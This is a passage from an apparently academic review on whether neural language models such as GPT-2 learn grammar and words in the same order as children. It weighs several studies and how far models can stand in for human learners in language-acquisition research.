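Models seem to learn some broad grammatical patterns in the same order as children. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models with different random seeds and tested them on simple sentences, questions and relative clauses. Of the 48 models, 46 learned these structures in the same order as a group of 54 children.

The 46 matches between the models' learning order and the children's are weaker evidence than they look. Three items can come in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues calculated the probability of 46 matches as (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 10⁻³⁶. But the models shared a design and a corpus, and they tended to learn grammatical skills in the same order. If they had all followed one arbitrary order, it would have had a one in six chance of matching the children's, however many models there were.

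The tests were also very different. Researchers recorded which constructions the Hebrew-speaking children used at home, while the models had to choose singular or plural verbs in English sentences. In the hardest sentences, the models did no better than chance when a nearby noun suggested the wrong form, so they had probably learned a shortcut rather than the structure of a relative clause.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints. They compared the next words it predicted after different verbs, such as "give … to the" and "walk … to the". The first usually leads to a person or group and the second to a place. For two sets of predictions, *P* and *Q*, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

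D(*P*, *Q*) = ½KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and increases as they differ more. Verbs of giving became distinct from verbs of motion about 50 steps before verbs within either class became distinct from each other. With another pair of classes, both distinctions began to appear at the same time. Jian and Manning conclude that the network learned general categories before it learned how individual verbs are used, as some theories propose children do. A simple model that only counted words learned these in the opposite order, so the pattern did not follow automatically from word frequencies.

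Within the first 100 steps, the network learned which verbs take an object. It then learned the verb classes, and it learned relative clauses only after about step 1,000. The order was the same for three random seeds. Jian and Manning consider this order consistent with children's development, but they did not test children, and they accept that it could come from how often each construction occurs. They also studied only one network design and one language.

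The two studies found differently shaped learning curves. Evanson and colleagues found that accuracy on both early and late skills improved from the beginning, whereas Jian and Manning found that each pattern started to emerge at a different time. The studies used different measures and different tests of relative clauses, but both found that relative clauses came last. This supports the idea that the order of learning is safer to compare than the shape of the curve.

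Models do not learn words in the same order as children. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared models with children on 305 English words, using three training corpora and nine measures of when a model had learned a word. No correlation between the models and the children was above 0.31. Children tended to learn concrete words earlier, while the models tended to learn them later.

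Word frequency affects models and children differently. In Ficarra and colleagues' largest corpus, it explained 61% of the variation in one measure of the models' learning, but less than 1% for children. This is consistent with the strong effect of frequency in Portillo López's study, because that study included only nouns. When all kinds of word are analysed together, words like "the" hide the effect of frequency, because they are extremely common but children start to say them late.

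Some of the mismatch may come from the measures. Many of Ficarra and colleagues' nine measures correlated weakly or negatively with one another, so they cannot all be good measures of the same thing. A better measure might show a closer match with children. For now, agreement on a few constructions is not a reason to expect agreement on words, or on constructions that nobody has compared.

### Models without human data

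Researchers most want to use a model when they cannot test people, for example to find out whether children could learn a language that no community speaks. But to know whether the model is a good substitute, they seem to need the result of the experiment they cannot do. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes this problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses in relation to animal experiments in his book *Across the Boundaries*.

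Aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but experiments did not find this effect in mice. Researchers could not give aflatoxins to people to find out which animal was the better guide, but they could compare how the three species process the poison. At one stage, mice have a very effective way of making it harmless that rats and people lack. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for people without observing the whole path from poison to cancer in a human experiment.

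Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. In language learning, researchers could compare the mistakes that people and models make, how quickly they forget, or how much the distance between words affects them. Similar results would make it more likely that a language is hard for people and models for the same reason. But it is harder to tell which stages matter in language learning than it was for aflatoxins. Researchers knew a good deal about how aflatoxins damage cells before they compared species, whereas nobody has an equally detailed account of how a child gets from hearing sentences to knowing a grammar.

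### Linking hypotheses

Like Kallini and Potts, Frank wants researchers to state linking hypotheses. Even "learning a language" needs a definition, because there is no built-in point at which a model has learned one. Kallini and Potts would treat learning as a matter of degree in people too.

The main advantage of an explicit hypothesis, such as Kallini and Potts's proposed link between a model's memory and human memory, is that it can turn out to be wrong. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested a version of this hypothesis in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They changed the weights that a Transformer gives to earlier words when it predicts the next one, reducing them with distance so that words further back had less influence.

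The models predicted text less well when forgetting began immediately. When the nearest three to seven words stayed intact, forgetting improved both prediction and grammar scores. But the surprisal of these models predicted adults' reading times less well.

The result does not rule out a useful link between the two kinds of memory. These models may not have forgotten in the way people do, and they made about 200 passes through 10 million words, so they could memorise again what they had lost. But the result shows that a linking hypothesis needs its own evidence, even when it is plausible.

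### Shared tasks

The most convincing reply is to check a model on languages that people can also learn before using it on languages that they cannot, because the check could show that the model is wrong. The small artificial languages that are easier for people have usually been easier for networks too, but researchers have made few direct comparisons. If a model correctly predicted which language people find easier in eight out of ten independent comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 44% to 97%.

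The comparisons also need to resemble the cases where researchers want to use the model. Most tasks given to both models and people involve adults, small vocabularies and about an hour of training. Success on these does not show that the model would match a child after several years of learning. Researchers could make the test stricter by publishing the model's predictions before running the human experiment, and by choosing artificial languages for which the participants' native language favours a different answer from the model's.

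### Agreement among networks

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that an explanation becomes more convincing each time it still holds when the network's design or settings change, because it is then less likely to depend on a particular design or setting.

But networks can also develop alike for reasons that have little to do with people. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared Transformers with two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV, using more than 1,400 checkpoints. All the models went through similar phases. Word frequency, the probability of short word sequences, and similarity in meaning between a word and its context explained up to 98% of the variation in their predictions for individual words. The models may have developed alike because they all learned by predicting text.

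Repeating a result with another text-predicting network helps rule out a peculiarity of one design as the explanation, but not a difference between all such networks and people. It would be more useful to vary those differences. Researchers could limit the models' memory, reduce the number of passes through the training data, or add images and conversation, then check whether the same language remains easier to learn.
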